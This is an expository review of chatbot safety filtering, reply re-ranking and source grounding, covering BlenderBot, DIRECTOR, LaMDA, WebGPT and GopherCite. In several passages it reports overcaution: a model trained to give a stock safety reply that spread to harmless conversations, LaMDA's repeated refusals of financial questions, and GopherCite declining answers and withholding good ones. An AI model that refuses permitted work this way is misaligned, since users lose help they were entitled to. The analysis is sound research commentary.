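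None of these figures measure how many unsafe replies the layer stopped, because the researchers report no live test without it. The original classifier performed poorly on real traffic, with an F1 score of 51 on labelled messages from the deployment, while a classifier retrained partly on such messages scored 98. This comparison puts the original at a disadvantage, because any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. Retraining also lowered the score from 86 to 79 on messages that crowdworkers had written to fool classifiers.

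### DIRECTOR: scoring each token

Both the fallback and re-ranking act on finished replies. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, instead built a model that scores each possible next token for safety while it writes. The network has two output layers. One gives the usual probability of each token, and the other estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that the text stays acceptable if that token comes next. The model multiplies them:

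P(token) = P_LM(token) × P_safe(token)^γ / Z

P_LM is the ordinary language-model probability, γ sets the weight of the safety estimate, and Z rescales the results so they add up to one. At γ = 0, the model is an ordinary generator.

In an invented example, a reply begins "You are" and the ordinary probabilities for the next word are 50% for "stupid", 30% for "right" and 20% for "kind". The safety estimates are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With γ = 1, "stupid" falls to 10%, while "right" rises to 54% and "kind" to 36%. With γ = 5, the value Arora and colleagues used for safety, "stupid" falls to almost zero. The model makes this choice before it generates the rest of the sentence.

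The two output layers share the rest of the network, so the extra computation is small. DIRECTOR took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary generator and 0.25 for re-ranking. FUDGE, an earlier method that scored tokens with a separate classifier, took 2 seconds.

The safety test used toxic Wikipedia comments as prompts for a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot. A classifier labeled 60.7% of the ordinary generator's replies as safe, compared with 74.6% after re-ranking and 90.3% with DIRECTOR. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 56.1%, 66.6% and 86.2%.

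Re-ranking can only choose from the replies the generator has written. If a user sends an insult and every candidate reply is also insulting, the ranker picks the mildest one. According to the paper's appendix, the same classifier ranked the candidates and judged the results, so a ranker that follows the classifier's score will choose a passing reply whenever there is one. For the quarter of prompts where re-ranking failed, then, probably none of the candidates was acceptable.

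Re-ranking would have done much better with independent candidates. If each had a 60.7% chance of being safe, four would have given 98% of prompts at least one safe reply. But the candidates came from beam search, which in Meena's case produced ten variations on two sentences. Arora and colleagues didn't test re-ranking on randomly sampled candidates, which would have been a stronger baseline.

It is also unclear how much of DIRECTOR's advantage comes from scoring tokens. When Arora and colleagues froze the generator and trained only the new output layer, safety fell to 77.5%, barely above re-ranking. They attribute the drop to a weaker classifier. But training the whole network on safety data may also have improved the generator, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

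Human raters compared DIRECTOR with the ordinary generator on 150 prompts, but they did not compare it with re-ranking. They judged 107 of DIRECTOR's replies (71%) safe, against 54 of the generator's (36%). The improvement is therefore real, but both rates are well below the classifier's estimates.

Shuster and colleagues report human ratings of DIRECTOR and re-ranking for general quality, but not for safety. They trained both methods on people's good-or-bad labels. With SeeKeR, a search-based chatbot, as the generator, people rated 49.3% of the original replies good, 53.7% after re-ranking and 55.5% with DIRECTOR. Re-ranking had the slightly higher overall score, 3.55 against 3.48. When the generator writes a good reply about half the time, re-ranking usually has a good candidate to choose, so DIRECTOR's steering of each token has almost no advantage over it.

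### Safe examples in the prompt

One way to improve a generator's first drafts without further training is to show it examples of good replies. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) searched a collection of 42,000 conversations for ones similar to the user's message in which someone had replied well to an unsafe remark. They put ten of these into the prompt ahead of the current conversation. An operator who discovers a new kind of attack can respond by adding examples.

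Researchers compared the method with three others on the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, using messages designed to provoke unsafe replies. Automatic measures included the share of replies a classifier labeled safe and the share a second model rated as fitting the conversation.

| Method | Safe | Fits the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generator | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Ten retrieved examples | 77.6% | 87.0% |
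| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Self-Debias | 67.2% | 85.4% |
| DIRECTOR | 79.8% | 72.0% |

Self-Debias uses the model's own estimate of what is toxic to steer the text it generates. DIRECTOR's replies were the safest by a small margin, but they fit the conversation much less well. It replied "Your opinion is quite wrong" to a remark that the Chinese will cheat at anything. Arora and colleagues had found almost no loss of quality, but they measured it on friendly conversations, where there is little toxicity to avoid.

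In a human comparison on 150 of these messages, a larger OPT model with retrieved examples was rated more engaging than a 30-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 in 55% of cases and less engaging in 22%. Meade and colleagues used only BlenderBot 3's reply generator, without search or memory, so the comparison did not test the bot as deployed.

Retrieved examples improve the generator, so they can work alongside a filter. If the filter misses 10% of unsafe replies and rejects 5% of safe ones, as in the earlier example, about 7% of the replies that pass would be unsafe with the ordinary OPT model, and about 3% with retrieved examples.

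### The design that lasted

Shuster and colleagues state that the released version of BlenderBot 3 did not yet use DIRECTOR, although Meta AI presented it as part of the system. DIRECTOR therefore did not replace the safety layer.

In their 2023 study, Xu and colleagues tried again to train safety into the generator, this time with messages from the deployment. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to give one fixed reply whenever the conversation turned unsafe. In the most adversarial conversations, the share of safe replies rose from about 60% to 99.4%. But the model also began giving the fixed reply in harmless conversations, much as earlier chatbots overused "I don't know", and the share of its replies that a reward model rated good fell from 90% to 40%.

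Two changes fixed most of this. The researchers varied the stock reply to mention something the user had just said, which brought the rating back to 88%. They then added harmless conversations in which the stock reply counted as a mistake, and the rating returned to 90%, with safety at 99.6%. The same classifier that picked out the unsafe training examples also produced these safety figures, so they are probably too high.

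Despite these results, Xu and colleagues kept the separate classifier in deployment as a second safeguard. Current assistants also combine safety training with separate classifiers.

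## LaMDA: a safety filter followed by quality ranking

Google's LaMDA (2022) combined a safety filter with a ranker trained on people's judgements, whereas Meena ranked its candidates by the generator's probabilities and BlenderBot checked a single reply for safety. When testers sent LaMDA provocative messages, crowdworkers judged 95.2% of its replies safe, compared with 88.0% for the same model before fine-tuning. Google changed the generator and the selection method at the same time and published no test that separates their effects.

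### One model that writes and judges

LaMDA is a family of three language models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan and colleagues trained them on 1.56 trillion words, with half of the mix coming from conversations on public forums and the rest mostly from Wikipedia, programming sites and other web pages. They then fine-tuned each model both to write replies and to score them.

Both jobs are next-token prediction, so the training examples are ordinary strings of text. A writing example contains the conversation so far, a marker word and a reply, and training penalises the model only for its predictions of the reply. A judging example adds the name of an attribute and a rating, and training penalises the model only for its prediction of the rating. The published examples all use the same short exchange:

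| Job | Conversation so far | Reply | Attribute | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | "What's up?" | "not much." | – | – |
| Judging | "What's up?" | "not much." | SENSIBLE | 1 |
| Judging | "What's up?" | "not much." | INTERESTING | 0 |
| Judging | "What's up?" | "not much." | UNSAFE | 0 |

To score a new candidate, the system adds the attribute name after the reply and takes the model's probability for the desired rating, which is 1 for the quality attributes and 0 for UNSAFE. If the model gives "0" a probability of 0.93 after UNSAFE, the candidate's safety score is 0.93.

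Judging takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply while generating it. Suppose the conversation is 300 tokens long and the model generates 16 candidates of 20 tokens each. Scoring four attributes at two tokens each adds 8 tokens per candidate, or 128 in total. A separate judge would have to process those 128 tokens plus the 300 tokens of conversation and the 320 tokens of candidates. But a separate judge can be much smaller than the generator, so sharing one network saves the most compute when judging requires a large model.

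Using the same model to write and score replies may also have a drawback. Both functions were trained on the same text, so a false claim that the model is likely to generate may also get a high score. Thoppilan and colleagues didn't compare this setup with a separate scoring model.

The fine-tuning took little computation. For the largest model, it ran for 36 hours on 64 chips, which is about 0.16% of the chip time used in the original training (57.7 days on 1,024 chips).

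### The threshold and the ranking formula

The system first drops every candidate whose safety score falls below a threshold. It then ranks the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and shows the user the highest. Sensible and specific mean what they meant for Meena. A reply is interesting if it would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it is witty, unexpected or insightful. Google's researchers added this third attribute because a reply can be sensible and specific and still be useless. Their example is a bot that explains how to throw a ball by telling the user to pick it up and then throw it.

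Suppose a user complains that the neighbour's dog barks all night, and the threshold is 0.80. The candidates and numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Perhaps it's rehearsing for something." | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 2.94 |
| B. "Slip something into its food to knock it out." | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 4.00 |
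| C. "Have you told your neighbour? Some owners sleep through it." | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.55 |

B has the highest ranking score, but the filter has already removed it. C beats A because sensibleness has triple weight. With equal weights, A would have won by 1.70 to 1.65, and the user would have got a joke that a fair number of people might not follow.

Thoppilan and colleagues say only that the weight of three worked well, but their labeling rules make it easier to interpret. A reply that isn't sensible automatically counts as not specific, and one that isn't specific automatically counts as not interesting. Every reply therefore falls into one of four classes, worth 0 points if it makes no sense, 3 if it is merely sensible, 4 if it is also specific and 5 if it is interesting as well. The formula gives a candidate's expected score under the model's predictions. Most of those points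 come from making sense, so an interesting candidate has to be nearly as likely to make sense as a dull one to rank above it.

An operator can raise the threshold for a riskier application, and can also adjust the ranking. For a version of LaMDA that recommended music, the researchers ranked replies containing YouTube links higher.

The paper leaves out details that someone rebuilding the system would need: the filter's threshold, the number of candidates the fine-tuned model generates, how often the filter rejects a candidate, and what the user sees when no candidate passes.

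### Who labelled what

For the quality labels, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on any subject, of 14 to 30 turns each. Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each of LaMDA's replies was sensible, specific and interesting, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each attribute. A reply counted as having an attribute if at least three of the five answered "yes".

The safety labels came from 8,000 shorter conversations, each 5 to 10 turns long. In some, people chatted naturally, in others they raised sensitive topics, and in the rest they tried to provoke an unsafe reply. Three crowdworkers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives. A reply counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of the three said the reply did not violate it.

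The objectives fall into three groups:

- **Harm.** Replies shouldn't encourage violence, self-harm or dangerous activities, promote things such as gambling, alcohol or weapons, reveal risky personal information, or contain explicit sexual content or gratuitous profanity. Medical and financial advice are also off limits.
- **Unfair treatment.** Replies shouldn't contain slurs, incite hatred, dehumanise people, or claim that one group is inferior to another.
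- **Misinformation and divisive opinion.** Replies shouldn't repeat conspiracy theories or contradict expert consensus. They also shouldn't take a position for or against a political party or candidate.

These safety objectives are much broader than the offensiveness that BlenderBot's classifier learned to detect. Even sound advice about a tax return would violate the first group. In one published conversation, a user asks for Ford's share price and then whether to buy. LaMDA gives the price but suggests a financial adviser for the second question, and it keeps refusing to advise as the user grows impatient over several messages. The refusals comply with the objectives, though the user may not have found them very helpful.

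Of 48,348 labelled replies, 41,810 (86.5%) were safe. Crowdworkers marked 5,570 as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation. These counts add up to more than the number of unsafe replies, so some replies must have violated more than one group of objectives.

Under the voting rule, a reply can count as safe even if two of the three crowdworkers objected to it. If one flags it as harmful and another flags it as biased, each objective still has two "no" votes. But a "maybe" counts against the reply, which makes the rule stricter. The paper doesn't report how often either happened.

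### Results on safety and quality

Thoppilan and colleagues tested quality on the same 1,477 short conversations as the Meena study, and safety on 1,458 provocative turns held out from the conversations in which people had tried to break the model. Each system wrote the next reply. Crowdworkers judged it by the voting rules above, so LaMDA couldn't score well simply by producing replies that its own classifier rated highly.

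| Model | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 2 billion parameters | 84.8% | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| Untuned, 8 billion | 87.5% | 79.1% | 46.5% | 11.3% |
| Untuned, 137 billion | 88.0% | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Tuned for quality and safety, 137 billion | 94.6% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 93.8% | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 93.5% | 88.0% | 77.4% | 22.2% |
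| LaMDA, 137 billion | 95.2% | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

The three rows labelled LaMDA show the finished system, which can also look up facts. Looking up facts makes very little difference to these scores. At 137 billion parameters, safety changes by 0.6 points and sensibleness by half a point in the opposite direction, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Making the untuned model almost 70 times larger raised safety by only 3.2 points, and nearly all of that gain came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. In Google's announcement, Thoppilan and colleagues write that safety doesn't seem to benefit from scale alone. That slightly overstates the result, because a 3-point difference on 1,458 replies is probably not due to chance. The gain was probably small because a model trained to predict web text learns to imitate the unsafe parts too, and a larger model imitates all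 of it more accurately. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was much safer than the untuned 137-billion-parameter one.

Model size affected the gains in sensibleness more than the gains in safety. Compared with the untuned model of the same size, the finished system scored 5.2 points higher on sensibleness at 2 billion parameters, 8.9 at 8 billion and 12.1 at 137 billion. The safety gains were 9.0, 6.0 and 7.2 points, with no such trend. One explanation is that a small model can learn to recognise most unsafe replies, but recognising a reply that doesn't follow from the conversation takes a more capable model. Larger models may also have learned more from the fine-tuning data about how to write replies.

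Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that an untuned model would have to be several orders of magnitude larger to reach 92.3% sensibleness. If sensibleness kept rising at the rate seen between the smallest and largest models, the model would need more than a million times as many parameters.

Crowdworkers also wrote replies for comparison. LaMDA's replies were more often interesting, nearly as good on some other measures, and clearly less safe. The researchers call this a weak baseline because the crowdworkers had little training and no particular incentive to write interesting replies.

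The published sample replies illustrate the percentages. When asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the untuned model answered "Uranium," while LaMDA told the user to see a doctor. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, the untuned model suggested sending them to war. LaMDA objected to the premise and talked about bad luck and mental illness. The tuned reply isn't always better. When a user said they felt depressed, LaMDA recommended watching stand-up comedy and forgetting about it, whereas the untuned model ended its list of suggestions with a psychiatrist.

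Safety and quality were measured on different messages. The paper has no quality ratings for the 1,458 provocative turns, so its results don't show whether the system avoided unsafe replies to them by answering vaguely, as a system often can. These turns were also left over from the collection that supplied the safety training data, and people had written them to provoke a model with no safety filter. Anyone attacking the finished system could instead have looked for messages that got past its filter.

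### How much of the gain came from selection?

Untuned LaMDA drew 16 candidate replies and, like Meena, showed the one with the highest likelihood, adjusted for length. Going from one candidate to 20 had improved Meena's quality score by about 10 points, so a single reply from untuned LaMDA would probably have rated lower in quality than the published baseline. Nobody reported how ranking by likelihood affected safety, so a single reply could have been more or less safe.

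The fine-tuned system also had a different generator. Google's researchers ran the safety and quality classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data, kept the 800,000 that scored well, and trained the generator on those. The same judgements therefore shaped the candidates before the filter and ranker ever saw them. A full test would have needed six combinations, and the paper reports two:

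| Generator | One reply | 16 replies, most likely one shown | Safety filter and quality ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | not reported | 88.0% safe, 80.2% sensible | not reported |
| Trained on the 800,000 turns | not reported | not reported | 94.6% safe, 92.8% sensible |

The two reported results differ in both row and column, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the filter and ranker. The missing top-right result would show how the filter and ranker perform on the original candidates, and the missing bottom-middle result would show the effect of the training alone.

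The training data changed in form as well as quality. According to the announcement, the generator learned from conversations between two people, whereas the original data included forum threads with many participants. Some of the untuned model's worst replies read like forum comments. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, it replied "Why was it removed?", which would make sense under a deleted post. Training on two-person conversations might have fixed such replies without any safety labels.

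A comparison with Meena also suggests that untuned LaMDA was unusually poor at conversation for its size, and that part of the later gain came from training it to hold a conversation. The untuned 137-billion-parameter model averaged 65% across sensibleness and specificity on the 1,477 conversations. The basic version of Meena, trained entirely on conversation, scored 72% on the same set with about a fiftieth of the parameters. The 7-point gap is only rough, because different crowdworkers rated the two systems, two years apart.

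The safety figures give a loose upper limit on the filter's effect. Quality and safety tuning, which included both the filter and a retrained generator, cut unsafe replies from about 175 to 79 out of 1,458, dividing the odds of an unsafe reply by 2.4. The hypothetical filter from the earlier calculation, which divides the odds by 9.5, would leave about 20. LaMDA's filter may have been weak, or its mistakes may have clustered on messages to which nearly every candidate was unsafe. Some of the 79 may also have been harmless replies that two crowdworkers happened to dislike. If the retrained generator was itself safer, which seems likely, the filter contributed less than the factor of 2.4.

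The closest thing to the missing experiment is Meta's *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022). The researchers collected people's good-or-bad ratings of chatbot replies and trained a small reward model, with 311 million parameters, to predict them. They used the model in two ways, citing LaMDA as a precedent for both. First, they used it to re-rank candidate replies, leaving the generator unchanged. Second, they had the generator write candidates for the training conversations and fine-tuned it on those the reward model ranked highest.

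With BlenderBot 2 as the generator, people rated 33.2% of the original replies good, compared with 36.1% after re-ranking and 36.4% after fine-tuning. Overall ratings out of five fell from 3.09 to 3.00 with re-ranking and to 2.83 with fine-tuning. On an automatic measure of word overlap with good answers, re-ranking raised the score and fine-tuning lowered it slightly. Changing the generator made far more difference. SeeKeR, the search-based chatbot mentioned earlier, is about the same size as BlenderBot 2, and people rated nearly half of its replies good before any selection.

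These results make it hard to credit LaMDA's quality gains mainly to the ranker, but they don't settle the question. Meta's researchers fine-tuned on the model's own candidates, while Google used real conversations. Meta's researchers also measured only quality, not safety, and they didn't combine this kind of fine-tuning with re-ranking, so it isn't clear whether the gains from the two methods would add together.

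The BlenderBot experiments described earlier are a better guide to safety, and in them a classifier helped much more as a separate layer than when it was used to retrain the generator. If LaMDA behaved similarly, its filter accounts for more of the safety gain than training on the 800,000 turns does. The comparison is imperfect because BlenderBot could always use a stock reply, while LaMDA needed a safe one among its own candidates.

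### Weaknesses in the safety score

A vote among three people is an unreliable way to label safety when people disagree. If 40% of the population would flag a reply for the same reason, a majority of three randomly chosen crowdworkers will flag it about 35% of the time. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how their crowdworkers disagreed.

Google researchers later had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, drawn from the 8,000 that LaMDA's team had collected (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). They discarded the ratings of 19 careless raters. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority rated them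 safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

About half the sample was already labeled unsafe, so the disagreement would be smaller across ordinary conversations. But if LaMDA's crowdworkers were similarly lenient, its classifier learned to pass replies that a specialist would have rejected, and the 95.2% figure is too high by the specialists' standard. The specialists aren't necessarily right, though, as Aroyo and colleagues argue that people from different backgrounds can have good reasons to disagree about safety and that a single correct label may not exist.

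LaMDA's developers acknowledge other limits. Most of their testers found common problems but missed rare ones, which can be the most serious. Because all the objectives are combined into one score, an operator can't be strict about medical advice and relaxed about mild swearing. The label is also binary, so a rude word and instructions for an assault both score 0. The objectives reflect US norms, and the annotators all worked in the US, with people aged 25 to 34 over-represented.

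A filter that checks replies one at a time can't detect some harms. If a model rarely mentions women when it talks about chief executives, no single reply breaks a rule, and the pattern appears only across thousands of them. Such a filter would also miss a user slowly becoming dependent on the chatbot. Generating more candidates or setting a stricter threshold wouldn't help with either problem.

### From LaMDA to Bard

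The public encountered LaMDA mainly through Bard, the chatbot Google announced in February 2023. Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* describes a "much smaller" version of LaMDA, not the 137-billion-parameter model from the paper. This version needed less computing power, so it could serve more people. A smaller model also needs less computing power to generate several candidate replies.

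Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) say that it often showed several drafts and let the user pick one. Users therefore did part of the selection that LaMDA's ranker had done alone. Hsiao and Collins don't give the ranking formula or any safety rates, so we can't assume that the LaMDA paper's results hold for Bard.

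By 10 May, Google had already moved Bard from LaMDA to a more capable model, PaLM 2, according to the company's *What's ahead for Bard*. Google later renamed Bard as Gemini, and in July 2024 Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* still described a system that drafts several replies, checks each one for safety and ranks the rest by quality.

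## Grounding replies in sources: LaMDA, WebGPT and GopherCite

LaMDA's safety filter and quality ranker score a reply without checking it against sources, so a false claim that sounds right can pass both. Google therefore trained LaMDA to search for evidence and rewrite its draft. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) instead generated up to 64 answers, each with quoted evidence, and showed the one that a reward model scored highest. In both groups' tests, choosing among many answers improved on a single answer from the same generator by more than reinforcement learning did.

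### LaMDA's search loop

LaMDA can call a toolset containing a calculator, a translator and a search system. The toolset sends one line of text to all three and returns their outputs. For "135+7721" the calculator returns "7856", and for "How old is Rafael Nadal?" the search system returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". The search system can also return snippets of web pages with their links.

After the model drafts a reply, it runs again with the draft in its input. The first word of the new output marks whether the rest goes to the toolset or to the user. If it goes to the toolset, the system adds the result to the input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the output is marked for the user. A cap on the number of queries, four in the published example, prevents the loop from running forever.

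Thoppilan and colleagues trace the loop for a user who asks what LaMDA thinks of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures:

1. The draft praises her later work and adds that she inspired the painter Miró. This is very unlikely, because Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, by which time Miró's active years, which began in 1918, were over.
2. The model searches for "Miró and Gascoigne". The top snippet, from an Australian gallery's website, describes how she came to art late in life and doesn't mention Miró.
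3. The model repeats the query and gets the second-ranked snippet, which mentions that she practised ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before she took up sculpture.
4. The final reply leaves out Miró, tells the user about the flower arranging and links to the gallery's page.

The model found no support for the claim about Miró and replaced it with something it could support, though the search didn't show that the claim was false. Replacing unsupported claims this way would also remove true ones that a search misses. The rewrite also dropped the remarks about her later work, the only part of the draft that answered the question.

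The model learned this from crowdworkers who did the same job by hand. When a reply made a claim beyond common knowledge, they researched it with the same toolset and rewrote the reply, adding links where they had used web pages. This produced 40,000 turns of training data. For another 9,000 turns, people marked the model's queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect, to train it to rank them.

The LaMDA paper doesn't make it entirely clear where the search falls in the sequence. Its introduction puts the search after the safety filter and before the final ranking, but its detailed description starts from a single draft. If the introduction is right and 16 drafts each used four queries, one reply could require 64 searches. The correct and incorrect labels suggest that the model scores its rewrites for quality. The paper mentions no second safety check, so a rewrite could bring in unsafe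 material from a web page after the filter has run. The finished system was no less safe than the version without search, although the people who wrote the test messages weren't trying to steer its searches towards harmful pages.

### What the search added

Among replies that make claims about the world, groundedness is the share whose claims are supported by authoritative sources. Informativeness is the share of all replies that make such supported claims. A reply like "That's a great idea" makes no claim about the world, so it lowers informativeness but doesn't affect groundedness. Among replies that make claims, excluding well-known facts such as that horses have four legs, citation accuracy is the share that include links to their sources. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether the linked page supports the claim.

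Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA on 784 conversation turns on many topics, with three crowdworkers checking each reply. It scored 73.2% for groundedness and 65% for citation accuracy. The last two columns below can be calculated from the others, because dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make claims.

| Model, 137 billion parameters | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies making claims | Replies with unsupported claims |
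|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
| Tuned for quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| LaMDA, with search | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

About two-thirds of the gain in groundedness came before the model could search. The quality and safety labels may explain this, since crowdworkers marked factually wrong replies as not sensible and some misinformation as unsafe. Search then added 5 points, but the share of all replies with unsupported claims fell only slightly. With search, the model mainly made claims more often, and most of the additional claims were supported.

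Search didn't make up for a weak generator either. The 2-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 53.0% with search, less than the untuned 137-billion-parameter model without it.

A link can also make a wrong answer look as if it had been checked. One user asked how many apples would be left after giving away 18,371 of 184,624. LaMDA, which had access to a calculator, answered that six would be left and linked to a homework-help site. The correct answer is 166,253.

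### WebGPT: 64 browsing sessions

WebGPT is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-based web browser. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave the model commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and quote a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the passages it has quoted.

The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 recorded sessions in which people used the same browser. Next, people compared pairs of its answers, and about 16,000 of these comparisons trained a reward model. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

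The largest version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers and showed the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred this answer to a single answer from the same generator 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also used the reward model for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's weights so that it writes higher-scoring answers. People preferred a single answer from the retrained generator to one from the original only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than just picking the best of 64 answers from the original generator.

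One likely reason is that each candidate comes from its own browsing session. Sixty-four sessions can visit many more pages than one, and the reward model chooses among their results. The 68% therefore reflects wider searching as well as the selection of the best-written answer. Reinforcement learning also makes a generator's answers less varied, which leaves a ranker less to choose from.

The gain is large compared with that from a bigger generator. On the reward model's scale, a 68% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points. Nakano and colleagues estimated that doubling the generator's size added roughly 0.09 points. At that rate, the 230-fold increase from their smallest model to their largest would add about 0.7 points, though the trend was noisy, so the comparison is rough. They also found that sampling a very large number of candidates wasn't the best use of computation,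 and settled on 4 candidates for the smallest model and 16 for the middle one.

People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time. With the references removed, people preferred these answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

### GopherCite: ranking answers with quotes

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which sends the user's question to Google unchanged and takes the top results instead of learning how to search. It then cycles through these documents, writing each candidate reply from a single one. A candidate consists of a claim and a quotation, and the system can restrict the model's choice of tokens so that the quotation matches the document word for word. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 33,000 rated pairs,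 scores the claim and quotation together, without access to the rest of the document.

Raters counted an answer as good if it was a reasonable reply to the question (plausible) and the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true (supported). The test set had 115 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, and 121 from ELI5. The generator was the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, fine-tuned on answers that raters had approved, with or without reinforcement learning afterwards.

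| Generator | Natural Questions, one answer | Natural Questions, best of 64 | ELI5, one answer | ELI5, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 50.4% | 80.0% | 36.4% | 57.9% (of 64) |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% | 46.3% | 66.9% (of 16) |

LaMDA's developers never published a comparison like this one. Selection alone added 30 points on Natural Questions and 22 on ELI5, while reinforcement learning alone added about 10 on each. Combining them gave the best result on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions. The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so the large gains are reliable, but the difference between the two best-of-64 scores on Natural Questions could be chance. For comparison, the answers and evidence supplied with Natural Questions scored 83.5%.

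The reported gain from selection is somewhat inflated for two reasons. Menick and colleagues chose 64 and 16 candidates for their headline results because those numbers scored best in the same tests. Also, a single answer draws on only one document, whereas 64 candidates draw on several. When the researchers restricted the sources to Wikipedia, one answer scored 58.3% and the best of 64 scored 74.8%, a gain of about 17 points instead of 30. Pages on the open web probably vary more in quality, so choosing among several candidates helps more there.

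Even 17 points is far more than the 3 points that re-ranking added for BlenderBot 2. GopherCite's candidates differ more because they come from different documents, and its reward model has a narrower task. Nakano and colleagues argue that people agree more often on whether a source supports a claim than on whether the claim is accurate, so the labels used to train such a reward model are less noisy.

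### Declining to answer

Menick and colleagues also let GopherCite reply "I don't know" whenever the best candidate's score fell below a threshold. When it answered 70% of the questions, about 90% of its answers on Natural Questions were good, up from 80%. On ELI5 the figure rose from 67% to about 80%.

Declining to answer some questions also withholds good answers, which the percentages don't show. Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, the system that always answers gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. The version that can decline gives about 63 good and 7 bad, so it withholds 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where it withholds about 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does.

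Menick and colleagues also trained their preference model to predict whether each answer, on its own, was supported and plausible. This may be why a fixed threshold worked, though one is normally risky with a preference model. The threshold separated good answers from bad ones better than the generator's own likelihood did.

### Supported but false

TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to it supported and plausible, but only 22.2% both true and informative. Gopher without citations scored 21.2% on the second measure, so quoting sources made almost no difference to how often the answers were true and informative.

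GopherCite can give a wrong answer even when it quotes a source accurately. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations do support the answers, in a way. Better answers are hard to support by quoting, because hardly anyone has published a page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. Claims that something has never happened are also hard to support with a quotation, since proving them might require checking a long list of cases.

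Sources can also be wrong. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, while WebGPT's raters had instructions to favour trustworthy sources. The best WebGPT model's answers to TruthfulQA were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. The two systems also had different generators and raters, so the instructions may not explain any difference in their results. WebGPT still used some very unreliable pages, and in one answer it claimed that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

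A quotation from a sound source can still mislead, for example when an answer cites one study and omits several that failed to replicate it. Ranking could make this worse, because the reward model selects the most convincing of 64 quotations without access to the evidence left out. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards this kind of cherry-picking. Both groups suggest using another model to search for evidence against the claim.

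*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a related method that looks for both supporting and refuting passages for each claim in an answer, and can leave the claim undecided. It separates refuted claims from ungrounded ones, which may be true but have no support in the retrieved passages. By that standard, LaMDA's claim about Miró was ungrounded, although the dates would have refuted it if the search had found them.

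### Choosing the citation instead of the answer

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, keep the answer's wording fixed and choose only its citations. The model answers from a long document and cites particular sentences after each statement. For every statement, the system samples ten candidate citations and scores each one by

log p(r|E) − log p(r|C without E)

Here r is the statement, C is the whole document and E is the cited sentences. The first term is high if the cited sentences alone are enough for the model to produce the statement. The second term is low if the model can't easily produce it without them. Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.30 given only the cited sentences and 0.05 given the rest of the document. The score is log(0.30/0.05), or about 1.8. Citing irrelevant sentences might give probabilities of 0.04 and 0.35, for a score of about −2.2.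 The method needs no human labels and no separate reward model.

| Method | Citation score (F1) |
|---|---|
| One citation per statement | 73.8 |
| Best of ten | 77.5 |
| Training on the chosen citations, then one citation | 77.9 |
| The same training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

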